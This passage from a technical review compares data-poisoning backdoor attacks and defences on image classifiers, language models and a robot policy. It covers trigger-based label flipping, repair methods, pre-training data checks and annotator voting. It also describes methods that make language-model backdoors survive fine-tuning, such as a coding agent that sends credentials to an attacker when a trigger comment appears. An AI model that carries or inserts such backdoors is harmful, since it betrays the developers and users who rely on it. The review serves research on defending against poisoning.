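| GCB | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23.9% | 87.7% | 87.0% |

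Most of the *BadNets* average comes from ABL. After the other eight defences, the patch still worked 3.3% of the time on average. ABL did badly in general, because it also reduced clean accuracy to between 41% and 77%, depending on the attack. After ABL, the blended picture worked 0.0% of the time, but clean accuracy was 58.6%, so few owners would keep that model.

The attacks also started from different success rates. Assuming the poisoning rate was 1%, as in the researchers' tests without a defence, the patch kept about 15% of its original success rate on average, the wave 69% and GCB 87%. The wave succeeded 99.5% of the time against ASD, compared with 80.4% without a defence. Either ASD strengthened the backdoor or the attack's success varies a lot between runs.

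GCB resisted six of the nine defences completely. Only MSPC brought its success rate under 70%, at a clean accuracy of 91.5%, about a point below the undefended model. Xu and colleagues attribute this resistance to the difference between the feature in the relabelled training images and the stronger version that the generator adds at test time. Their training curves offer some support for this explanation in the case of ABL, which flags examples that the network learns quickly. The network responded to the test-time trigger before it had fitted the relabelled training images, so ABL would tend to miss those images.

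Xu and colleagues tested five training methods that tolerate wrong labels against GCB, a label-only attack, and none stopped it. These methods are designed for scattered errors, whereas GCB's wrong labels are consistent with each other and with a feature in the image. Compression, colour changes and geometric distortion of the training images also failed to stop the attack, leaving its success rate between 97.6% and 100%.

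Nobody designed GCB to survive repair. Its resistance to most of the defences was a by-product of a trigger that is easy to learn.

### Repair on ImageNet

Lee and colleagues tested five repair methods on ImageNet models with backdoors: fine-tuning, fine-pruning, CLP, SAU (an unlearning method) and OTBR, which merges a pruned copy of the model with the original. Methods that need data were given 1% of the data. Every attack had a success rate of at least 97.7% before repair. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then attack success rate, after repair.

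| Attack | Accuracy before | CLP | Fine-tuning | SAU | Fine-pruning | OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | | | | | | |
| *BadNets* patch | 76.5% | 74.2%, 0.0% | 52.5%, 0.7% | 64.1%, 99.5% | 70.2%, 0.0% | 60.5%, 99.3% |
| Blended picture | 76.0% | 66.5%, 87.9% | 68.4%, 99.9% | 69.4%, 65.2% | 71.1%, 99.5% | 71.6%, 99.1% |
| Reflections | 75.7% | 67.8%, 87.2% | 66.8%, 92.3% | 69.0%, 37.1% | 69.9%, 48.5% | 54.3%, 98.4% |
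| Warping | 76.2% | 77.3%, 13.7% | 68.1%, 0.0% | 70.6%, 0.2% | 71.3%, 0.0% | 69.4%, 90.8% |
| DAR, frequency | 74.6% | 73.9%, 99.9% | 69.1%, 99.8% | 68.4%, 100% | 68.3%, 100% | 60.5%, 100% |
| DAR, spatial | 73.1% | 78.4%, 0.0% | 71.4%, 35.2% | 64.3%, 99.8% | 65.5%, 43.6% | 64.9%, 100% |
| **ResNet-18** | | | | | | |
| DAR, frequency | 68.2% | 69.6%, 97.0% | 54.7%, 3.0% | 61.3%, 65.7% | 63.7%, 97.3% | 70.0%, 96.4% |
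| DAR, spatial | 67.2% | 70.1%, 0.0% | 56.3%, 21.6% | 60.4%, 95.5% | 63.3%, 50.8% | 68.3%, 96.2% |

CLP removed the spatial version of DAR on both networks with no loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning reduced the frequency version's attack success rate to 3.0% on ResNet-18, but lowered accuracy by more than 13 points. Fine-tuning and CLP both removed the *BadNets* patch from ResNet-50, but fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 24 points and CLP by about 2. None of the five methods reduced the frequency version's success rate below 99.8% on ResNet-50.

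Small differences in accuracy probably mean little in this table. CLP appears to raise the spatial model's accuracy to 78.4%, above the 76.7% of an unpoisoned ResNet-50. Pruning alone is unlikely to do that, so the accuracies after repair may come from a different sample of test images.

Across both papers, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, CLP removed most or all of the effect of patches and warping, but the blended picture still worked about nine times in ten. A patch covers few pixels, so the network may need a few very sensitive channels to detect it, and CLP removes such channels. A pattern spread over the whole image can take effect through small contributions from many channels. This can't be the full explanation, though, because warping also changes the whole image.

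The right remedy therefore depends on the attack, which the owner doesn't know. Without the trigger, the owner also can't measure how often the attack still succeeds after repair, and can see only the change in clean accuracy.

Published tests of defences give limited guidance. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences in their review work on a model after training, that more than 73% had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and that few had been tested against clean-label attacks. In their own experiments on CIFAR-100, PDB and a fine-tuning method called NAD reduced the success of simple triggers to 1% or less while keeping accuracy between 60% and 70%. The clean-label attack Narcissus was harder to remove, because the defences that suppressed it best also reduced accuracy to below 10%. The most usable compromise left a success rate of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%.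 On ImageNet, only one defence worked without making the model unusable, and it sifts the data before training.

### Image classifiers that keep learning new tasks

Even without deliberate repair, a backdoor can fade because the model keeps learning. In continual learning, a network learns tasks one after another, with some mechanism to stop it forgetting the earlier ones. Guo, Kumar and Tourani split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and put a backdoor into a ResNet-18 during the first task, leaving the other four clean.

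Ordinary backdoors did not last through continual learning. The researchers followed one image of a dog with a trigger that made the network classify it as a cat. The clean-label attack Narcissus stopped working at the second task, *BadNets* at the third, and an attack whose trigger varies from image to image at the fourth, though the order may differ for other images. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the prediction showed the network's response shifting from the trigger to the dog's face. Averaged over all five tasks, the three attacks had success rates of 73% to 75% under one continual-learning method, but that average includes the first task, before any forgetting.

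Guo, Kumar and Tourani then designed two attacks to persist. The first tampers with the training code so that the loss includes triggered examples with the attacker's label in every task. It averaged 92%, but this hardly tests survival, because the attacker's code can keep training the backdoor into the model.

The second attack controls only one task's training. The attacker estimates how strongly the loss depends on each neuron, takes the top 2%, and writes the backdoor into most of those by adding a fixed amount to their weights. Training then minimises

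$$L\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) + \max\big(0,\; L(f_\theta(x),\, y) - \varepsilon\big)$$

The second term is zero as long as the loss on clean images stays below $\varepsilon$, so the attacker tolerates a limited drop in ordinary accuracy. On the same five tasks, this attack had success rates between 82% and 93% under six continual-learning methods.

Whether the backdoor lasted depended on which neurons held it. Learning four more tasks changed 200 neurons that mattered for the first task by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 random neurons. When the researchers put the backdoor into random neurons, it failed from the second task onwards. The lasting version also survived I-BAU, with its success rate falling only from 90% to 88%, but for that test the attackers had added a term to the loss specifically to defeat I-BAU.

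### Language models after further fine-tuning

Further fine-tuning can remove plain backdoors from small language models almost entirely. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) taught models to answer "sorry, I cannot answer that" when a film review ended with a trigger. To simulate a user, they then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, and afterwards on mathematics and programming problems mixed with more clean reviews. The table compares a trigger made of rare words, a trigger optimised only to produce the target response, and P-Trojan, a trigger optimised to survive further fine-tuning.

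| Model | Trigger | At release | After clean reviews | After other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Rare words | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Optimised for the response | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Rare words | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Optimised for the response | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

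The rare words did better on the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, where they still worked 70% of the time after fine-tuning on clean reviews. The middle rows show that a backdoor that works perfectly at release can still be fragile.

P-Trojan's design follows from what one step of clean training does to the backdoor. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the loss on triggered prompts with the attacker's response, $G_{\text{bd}}$ its gradient, and $G_{\text{cl}}$ the gradient of the user's clean loss. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the approximation for a small learning rate $\eta$:

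$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta\, G_{\text{cl}}) \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^\top G_{\text{cl}}$$

Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions, making their product positive, and weakens it if they conflict. The P-Trojan attacker searches for trigger words that maximize the cosine of the angle between the two gradients at the model's last layer. Cui and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for rare words. The rare-word backdoor weakened despite its positive cosine, so the sign at the start does not reliably predict the effect of a whole training run.

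Zhan and colleagues tested a longer and more realistic training sequence on models that fix software by running commands. The trigger is a comment in the code, and the backdoor makes the model send a file of credentials to the attacker. The developer then fine-tunes the model on 5,000 clean examples of solved tasks and continues with reinforcement learning that rewards fixing bugs. The plain backdoors all succeeded 100% of the time at release. To make a backdoor last, the researchers' method, PersistBD, trains the model a little more before release, which is meant to strengthen the backdoor and align its gradient with the gradient of clean training.

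| Qwen coding model | Plain, after fine-tuning | Plain, after reinforcement learning | PersistBD, after fine-tuning | PersistBD, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning did nearly all the damage to the backdoors, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so changes of one or two points are noise. When the trigger appeared at the first possible place in the task, the plain backdoor's success rate in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which could also be due to chance.

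Another weakness of the 30B result is that inserting the backdoor cut the share of benchmark tasks the model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a developer would probably notice before any further training.

The attackers had no access to the developer's data in these experiments. In an earlier version, where some of the developer's data overlapped with the attackers', the plain backdoor kept a success rate of 40% on the 7B model and 49% on the 3B model after fine-tuning. On the 7B model, PersistBD reached 80% and an adapted P-Trojan 52%. P-Trojan's perfect scores on film reviews therefore don't carry over to a harder setting.

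Other work also found reinforcement learning to be a poor remedy. Zhan and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper on language models by Hubinger and colleagues (unrelated to the image attack Sleeper Agent). In that paper, a backdoor that made a model insert vulnerabilities into code survived reinforcement learning for safety. Such a backdoor may survive because a model that never sees the trigger during this stage never gets a low reward for responding to it.

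### A robot policy

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They wanted the robot to ignore its instruction whenever a particular object was on the table, and instead pick up that object and place it on a plate. They poisoned 1% of the demonstrations, but they also optimised the object's appearance and ran the training themselves, using clean and poisoned demonstrations to train separate sets of added parameters, which they merged at the end.

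In simulation, the robot completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of triggered trials. This rate fell to 77.4% after 1,000 steps of clean fine-tuning and to 73.4% after 5,000. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 95.2% to 94.6% and then 90.2% at the same points.

Huang and colleagues suggest that part of the decline reflects a general loss of skill. Their figures fit this for the later steps, when performance fell 4.0 points on the attacker's task and 4.4 on ordinary tasks. In the first 1,000 steps, however, it fell 9.0 points on the attacker's task and only 0.6 on ordinary tasks, so fine-tuning must have weakened the backdoor itself. The attackers optimised for a strong backdoor rather than a lasting one. They did not fine-tune a model backdoored by plain poisoning for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the design made this backdoor persist.

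### Whether ordinary data keeps a backdoor alive

According to Lee and colleagues, DAR survives distillation because it relies on channels that are also active on clean images. A backdoor could survive further training for the same reason. If the model still uses the features behind the backdoor on ordinary data, training has to preserve them.

The best evidence for this comes from Cui and colleagues, who found that clean examples of the attacker's target task kept the backdoor working. They fine-tuned the 1.5B model, backdoored with P-Trojan, on mathematics and programming, with and without clean film reviews in the mixture. With the reviews, the attack success rate was 100% and accuracy on reviews was 87.8%, compared with 67% and 80.8% without them.

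However, those reviews protected only P-Trojan. The user's second stage included them for every trigger tested, but the rare words still ended at 0% and 2%. Reusing the task protects a backdoor only if the backdoor also depends on the task in the right way.

Zhan and colleagues varied the agreement between gradients while holding the backdoor's initial strength roughly constant. The success rate after fine-tuning was generally higher when agreement was higher. When they varied initial strength and kept agreement close to zero, the success rate after fine-tuning rose from 23% to as much as 95%. A backdoor can therefore survive mainly because it was strong to begin with, even if training on clean data does little to reinforce it.

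The ImageNet repairs fit the shared-feature explanation poorly. Under that explanation, fine-tuning should have removed the blended picture backdoor, which relies on channels that contribute little on clean images, but it still worked 99.9% of the time. On the same network, fine-tuning cut the success rate of the spatial version of DAR to 35.2%, even though that attack relies on channels that clean images use heavily. Channel use therefore doesn't seem to predict whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning.

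In continual learning, the lasting backdoor worked in nearly the opposite way. Guo, Kumar and Tourani found that the neurons used by any two tasks overlapped by at most 6.4%, and their backdoor survived in neurons that later tasks barely changed. Freezing some of a language model's parameters had a similar effect in experiments by Cui and colleagues, where P-Trojan stayed at 100%.

In the single-step approximation, a backdoor grows stronger when the product of the gradients is positive and stays as it was when the product is close to zero. The product can be close to zero because the two gradients involve different parameters or because the clean gradient is very small. The clean gradient shrinks once a model has fitted the user's data, which may explain why repeating the same data has so little effect. When Zhan and colleagues trained the plain 7B model for another 3,100 steps on the original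 examples, the success rate fell from 20% to 17%, and 800 further steps lowered it only to 16%. Switching to examples the model had not seen lowered it to 2% after 3,100 steps. The new examples were records of failed attempts rather than solved tasks, and the run that used them was longer, so novelty may not be the only cause.

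## Checking labels and data before training

An owner who finds the poisoned examples before training can delete them instead of having to repair a backdoor later. Few researchers have worked on this stage, and less than 5% of the 183 defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed act before training.

Many of these checks still need a trial model. The owner trains one on the suspect data, uses it to find bad examples, discards it, and trains the real model on what is left.

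### Searching a trial model's internal features

Three well-known methods take the trial network's internal representations of all images with the same label and look for a subgroup that doesn't belong. In ResNet-32, each representation is a list of 64 numbers.

Activation clustering splits the images in each class into two groups, placing each image in the group whose average is nearer, and treats the smaller group as suspect.

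Spectral signatures looks for the direction in which a class varies most. If $\phi(x)$ is the list for image $x$, $\mu$ the average over the class and $v$ that direction, the image's score is

$$\big(v^\top(\phi(x) - \mu)\big)^2$$

To see why this can work, suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the class is poisoned, and the poisoned images differ from the clean ones by $\delta$ on average. The covariance of the class is then

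$$\Sigma = (1-\epsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \epsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}} + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\delta\delta^\top$$

The last term adds variance only along $\delta$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a $\delta$ of length 3, it adds 1.44. If the clean images vary by more than that in another direction, perhaps from light to dark backgrounds, $v$ may align with that direction instead and the poison goes unnoticed.

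SPECTRE tries to fix this by estimating the average and covariance of the clean images' features with methods that a minority of outliers cannot distort much. It then rescales the features so that ordinary variation is equal in every direction, which makes even a modest shift stand out. Its score also combines several unusual directions instead of relying on one.

Jha and colleagues ran all three against their label-only attack, FLIP, on CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining.

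| Trigger, number of flips | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, 500 | 87.2% | 84.8% | 85.3% | 0.2% |
| Wave, 1,000 | 99.4% | 96.3% | 98.4% | 1.3% |
| Wave, 1,500 | 99.8% | 86.3% | 79.4% | 1.7% |
| Corner patches, 500 | 99.6% | 95.9% | 96.8% | 0.3% |
| Corner patches, 1,000 | 99.5% | 96.0% | 99.6% | 0.7% |
| Corner patches, 1,500 | 99.9% | 96.4% | 98.3% | 3.4% |

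The first two methods mostly failed. Their results for the wave trigger with 1,500 flipped labels varied widely between runs, so they may have stopped the attack in a few runs. SPECTRE almost completely removed the backdoor every time. It also raised clean accuracy in that setting from 89.87% to 91.47%, because the model learned from fewer mislabelled trucks. Jha and colleagues urge practitioners to use SPECTRE even when they trust their images.

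There is a catch, however. SPECTRE sets the number of images it deletes from the number of poisoned examples, which an owner doesn't know.

### Features that never learned the labels

All three methods examine a network that has been trained on the labels being checked. FLIP's relabelled images become harder to find as they merge with the target class in the network's representation. Dey and Islam measured this effect by keeping the attack and the checks fixed and changing only the network that supplied the features. The attack was FLIP with the wave trigger and 1,500 flips, and the owner had no clean data and did not know which classes were involved.

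Their first check compares an image's label with those of its nearest neighbours. Let $\tilde{y}_i$ be the label that image $i$ carries, right or wrong, and $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ the $k$ images with the most similar features. The score is the share of neighbours with a different label:

$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbf{1}\big[\tilde{y}_j \neq \tilde{y}_i\big]$$

They used $k = 20$. If an image labelled "deer" has 17 neighbours labelled "truck", one labelled "car" and two labelled "deer", its score is 0.9.

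The second check compares the image with the average of each class, its prototype. With $f_i$ for the image's features and $\mu_c$ for the prototype of class $c$, all scaled to length 1, the score is

$$p(i) = \max_c\, f_i^\top \mu_c \;-\; f_i^\top \mu_{\tilde{y}_i}$$

This is zero when the prototype for the image's own label matches best, and it grows as another class's prototype fits better. Wrong labels also distort the prototypes, so the version that worked best on these features computes each prototype twice, leaving out the least typical 20% of the class's images the second time.

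The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped image scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the dog-to-cat attack, the nearest-neighbour check reached 0.546 on the features of the poisoned ResNet-32, barely better than guessing. The same check reached 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image encoder that was kept frozen and never trained on CIFAR-10 labels.

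Fitting the false labels had spoiled the ResNet-32's features for this check. To rule out the architecture as the cause, Dey and Islam trained the same network on the true CIFAR-10 labels, and the check reached 0.995. An owner can't use this version, since anyone who has the true labels doesn't need to check them.

A second measure, AUPRC, is higher when a check ranks images with flipped labels at the top of its list. A perfect check scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.03 here, which is the share of labels that are wrong.

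| Source of the features | Nearest neighbours, truck to deer | Nearest neighbours, dog to cat | Prototypes, truck to deer | Prototypes, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned ResNet-32 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-32 with true labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The poisoned model's loss on each image is easier to compute and is the standard signal for finding bad labels. On the dog-to-cat attack, it works somewhat better than the same model's features, but still not well enough to be useful. An owner who deleted the highest-loss images to catch 90% of the flipped labels would also lose 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck-to-deer attack and 29,393 in the dog-to-cat attack. With the prototype check on DINOv2 features, the owner would lose 69 and 2,082.

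Features from a network without the backdoor don't improve every detection method. Within the images labelled "cat" in the dog-to-cat attack, activation clustering scored 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's, far worse than guessing. Clustering only detects subgroups and doesn't use the label's meaning. The poisoned network forms such a subgroup as it learns the backdoor, but DINOv2 has learned no backdoor, and nothing in the pictures would cause its features to separate the flipped images that way.

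The encoder must also produce useful features for the type of image being checked. A nearest-neighbour classifier using only DINOv2's features labels CIFAR-10 images with 96.3% accuracy. Dey and Islam note that medical scans, satellite images or factory inspection photographs may not cluster as clearly by class, and they tested none of these.

### What deletion achieves

An owner has to decide how many suspect images to delete. Dey and Islam first counted the images for which more than half of the neighbours had a different label. They then deleted that many images, choosing those with the highest prototype scores, and retrained the network from scratch. For SPECTRE, they deleted the highest-scoring 20% of every class, because its scores are comparable only within a class.

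| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.47% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 90.94% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, prototypes | 2,981 (6%) | 92.23% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.33% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 89.12% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, prototypes | 2,728 (5%) | 91.88% | 24.3% |

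In the truck-to-deer attack, the prototype check removed the backdoor and brought accuracy within half a point of a network trained on true labels. SPECTRE reduced the attack's success rate almost as much, but to catch 90% of the flipped labels it had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled images, compared with 69 for the prototype check. Activation clustering and spectral signatures had to delete even more.

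The dog-to-cat backdoor survived in weakened form, as did car-to-truck (24.6%) and cat-to-dog (24.4%). SPECTRE's disadvantage on dog-to-cat is also partly due to the lack of information about the target class. With that information, it would catch 82.8% of the flips and wrongly flag 1,739 correctly labelled images, which is close to the prototype check's performance.

Similar classes are harder to check because a false label can look plausible. Dey and Islam counted how many images of one class would still agree with at least half of their neighbours if given the label of another. The count was zero for trucks labelled "deer", 72 for cars labelled "truck", 82 for cats labelled "dog" and 265 for dogs labelled "cat". The check removed the attack only for the pair with a count of zero. But this is a single case, and among the other three pairs a higher count didn't mean a more successful attack.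 An owner also can't compute the count exactly, because it requires the true labels.

Running the small encoder over all 50,000 images took about 8% of the time needed to train the network once, and computing the scores took a tenth of a second. SPECTRE needs a trial model, so checking the data and training the final network takes two full training runs, compared with about 1.08 for this check.

These results come from one dataset, one network, one trigger and one number of flips. Dey and Islam also found that the prototype check, which performed best in these tests, became much weaker against an attacker who knew about it.

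### Why a better detection score can leave a worse model

Each method in the table deleted 2,728 images. For the dog-to-cat attack, the nearest-neighbour check has a higher AUROC than the prototype check, but the attack succeeds about twice as often after its deletions. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, does even worse. The prototype figure differs slightly from the one above because it comes from a separate comparison.

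| Check on DINOv2 features, dog to cat | AUROC | AUPRC | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.967 | 0.35 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.35 | 67.3% |
| Prototypes | 0.951 | 0.73 | 25.7% |

A check with a higher AUROC can leave more flipped images in the training data, because AUROC covers the whole ranking of 50,000 images and the owner deletes only the top few thousand. Suppose one check spreads all 1,500 flipped images evenly over the top 5,000 places. On average, 1,750 of the 48,500 unflipped images rank above a flipped one, so the AUROC is about 0.96. Deleting the top 2,700 images removes 810 flipped images and leaves 690. Suppose a second check puts 1,350 flipped images at the very top and scatters the other 150 at random. Its AUROC is 0.95, but the same deletion leaves fewer than 150 flipped images.

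AUPRC is a better guide because it gives more weight to the top of the list, but it isn't perfect either. A variant of the nearest-neighbour check scored higher on both measures for both attacks, yet left slightly higher attack success rates, 11.4% against 8.6% on truck to deer and 56.9% against 53.6% on dog to cat. These gaps are small enough that they could come from differences between training runs. They may also arise because some flips contribute more to a backdoor than others, and neither measure reflects this.

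The number of flips caught depends on the threshold as well as the ranking. Requiring more than half of the neighbours to disagree catches 91.3% of the flips in the truck-to-deer attack and leaves about 130. The attack then succeeds 8.6% of the time, in line with the 12.4% that Jha and colleagues measured with 150 flips and no defence. In the dog-to-cat attack, the same rule catches only 67.7%. Setting the threshold at a natural gap between high and low scores catches 95.7% but deletes 5,917 images. Dey and Islam did not retrain a network after that deletion, so its effect on the backdoor is unknown.

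### Methods designed for wrong labels

Some training methods tolerate wrong labels, so the owner doesn't have to find them first. Self-paced learning starts with the examples the network finds easy and adds harder ones gradually. Bootstrapping trains on a mixture of the given label $y$ and the network's own prediction $p$,

$$y_{\text{new}} = \beta\, y + (1-\beta)\, p$$

so a network that has learned what trucks look like partly overrules the label "deer" on a picture of a truck. DivideMix uses the loss to split the data into trusted and suspect parts, and ignores the labels of the suspect part.

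Xu and colleagues also tested the five methods that failed to stop GCB, their label-only attack, against a variant of FLIP that used an optimised trigger and flipped 3% of the labels. The table gives attack success rates.

| Training method | FLIP variant, CIFAR-10 | GCB, CIFAR-10 | FLIP variant, CIFAR-100 | GCB, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.2% | 100% | 64.9% | 96.7% |
| Self-paced learning | 9.4% | 100% | 48.8% | 78.2% |
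| Perturbation-robust learning | 82.8% | 100% | 47.9% | 87.6% |
| Bootstrapping | 14.3% | 100% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| DivideMix | 24.4% | 100% | 64.5% | 86.7% |
| MentorMix | 35.6% | 100% | 80.3% | 92.7% |

Four of the five methods weakened the FLIP variant considerably on CIFAR-10. Self-paced learning worked best but lowered clean accuracy from 90.5% to 84.5%. These improvements did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where the FLIP variant was more successful with bootstrapping than with ordinary training. None of these methods would give much assurance to an owner who doesn't know which attack to expect.

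Xu and colleagues also tried CleanLab, which uses Confident Learning to compare each label with a model's predicted probabilities. The model gave GCB's false labels probabilities as high as those of many correct labels, or higher, and CleanLab did not separate them. Xu and colleagues caution that other models or settings might do better. Even when Confident Learning used DINOv2 features, FLIP had still reached a success rate of 51.3% for truck to deer.

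Checks that compare labels with what an outside encoder recognises may work better against GCB. The attack labels pictures of trucks and frogs that share a colour cast as "aeroplane", and an encoder that recognises trucks and frogs should reveal the mismatch. Dey and Islam didn't test GCB, but a method that relies on a different outside encoder stopped the attack completely.

### When the labels are correct

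That encoder is CLIP, which learned from images and captions from the web. The defence uses CLIP to divide a dataset into clean and suspect parts. Xu and colleagues, who developed the defence, compared it with six others on CIFAR-100. The table covers three of those six, including DBD, which first trains the network's internal features on the images alone and adds the labels later. It shows the success rates of four attacks, the third of which is clean-label.

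| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | DBD | CLIP-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 35.6% | 36.5% | 42.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Blended picture | 91.5% | 81.7% | 91.1% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Wave, correct labels | 77.7% | 72.1% | 71.3% | 92.2% | 0.4% |
| GCB | 96.7% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

DBD stopped GCB, which supports the idea that an owner should examine features that false labels haven't influenced. DBD did nothing against the blended picture or the wave. Both patterns cover whole training images, so a network can presumably learn to recognise them without any labels.

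The CLIP-guided defence lowered the wave attack's success rate to 0.4% and kept an accuracy of 70.1%, almost the same as without a defence. This is encouraging because a check for wrong labels can't detect the attack. An altered deer still looks like a deer, is labelled as one, and has other deer as its neighbours. The experiment would be worth repeating by other researchers, including on clean-label attacks that optimise their triggers.

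Some clean-label attacks are easier to catch than the wave. Hidden Trigger, for example, alters pictures of deer until a network represents them much like pictures of trucks with the trigger. The altered deer may then have trucks as neighbours in that network's features, so a nearest-neighbour check could flag them even though a person would agree with their labels. Deep k-NN, an early version of this check, was a defence against clean-label poisoning. The check depends on the altered images resembling another class in the network's features, and there is no reason to expect a deer with a faint checkerboard to do so.

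Abad and colleagues tested two defences that act on the data before training, Metasift and Incompatibility Clustering. Metasift kept attack success at 1% or less on ImageNet, with clean accuracy between about 66% and 80% on all four network designs, but it reduced clean accuracy to single digits on CIFAR-100 with the clean-label attack Narcissus. Even the simple *BadNets* patch still succeeded 93.8% of the time in one test of Incompatibility Clustering. Outlier filters such as spectral signatures usually preserved accuracy on CIFAR-100 but left the backdoors working. Abbasi and colleagues describe such filters as effective against many dirty-label and patch attacks, a more optimistic view than these results support.

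An attacker can also combine correct and false labels. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) add the trigger to source-class images labeled as the target class, as in a dirty-label attack, and to images of other classes that keep their correct labels. Training on the correctly labeled images makes the model ignore the trigger unless it appears on a source-class image.

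An ordinary attack on a single source class usually affects other classes too. With a *BadNets* patch on CIFAR-10, 54.3% of triggered images from other classes were also classified as the target class. The mixed-label version reduced this to 24.6%, while the success rate on the source class stayed at 92%. It required about 50 falsely labelled and 50 correctly labelled images.

Yang and colleagues tested this attack on detectors that inspect a finished model. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, identified the ordinary backdoor and its target class in 94% of trials but the mixed-label one in only 48%. The rate for their own improved detector dropped from 96% to 70%.

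They did not test checks on training data, which might make the attack less effective. Half of the altered images still have a false label, so a label check could find them. If the owner deletes those and misses the rest, the remaining altered images have correct labels and mostly teach the model to ignore the trigger.

### Asking several annotators

An owner who pays for labels can ask several people to label each image and take the majority vote. Suppose that a share $q$ of the annotators collude, that the owner assigns three annotators to each image at random, and that they vote independently. The colluders decide the label when they have at least two of the three votes:

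$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3$$

With $q = 0.1$ this is $0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028$, so a tenth of the annotators would control the labels of 2.8% of the images instead of 10%.

| Share of annotators who collude | One vote per image | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |

The protection weakens quickly as the group grows. It also depends on tasks being assigned at random. A group that can choose its own tasks, or one person with many accounts, could concentrate votes on the images that matter most.

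Honest mistakes also help the attacker. With $q = 0.1$, exactly one of the three annotators is a colluder on 24.3% of the images. If each honest annotator has a 5% chance of picking the same wrong label as the colluder, at least one of them will do so on about a tenth of those images. That would add 2.4 percentage points to the attacker's share, nearly doubling it. Such mistakes are more likely between dogs and cats than between trucks and deer.

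On CIFAR-10, 2.8% is 1,400 images, more than the 1,000 flips that gave FLIP a success rate of 99.4%. But the attacker can't choose which images these are, and only about 140 of them would be trucks. Even 150 flips chosen from the whole dataset gave FLIP's wave trigger a success rate of only 12.4%. When Jha and colleagues gave the attacker a random 20% of the data, about seven times the 2.8% here, 1,500 flips achieved a success rate of 21.8%. FLIP therefore looks unlikely to work against three independent votes per image when a tenth of the annotators collude.

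GCB is a greater concern, because it succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had access to only 10% of the images. For every image with the chosen feature that such an attacker relabelled, about nine others kept their correct labels. With control of 2.8%, the number would be about 35, so the backdoor should be harder to learn. However, the colluders would see 27% of the images while voting, which gives them plenty to search for a good feature. Xu and colleagues recommend labelling by several parties, but they did not test how well it stops their attack.

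Collecting three votes on every image also triples the cost of labelling. It would be cheaper to run a label check first and send only the suspicious images to trusted annotators. In the truck-to-deer attack, they would have reviewed about 3,000 images instead of casting 100,000 extra votes, and the owner could have kept the correctly labelled ones. Dey and Islam only deleted suspicious images, and they list relabelling as future work.

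None of this helps against a clean-label attack, where even a unanimous vote of honest annotators would confirm the label that the attacker wants.
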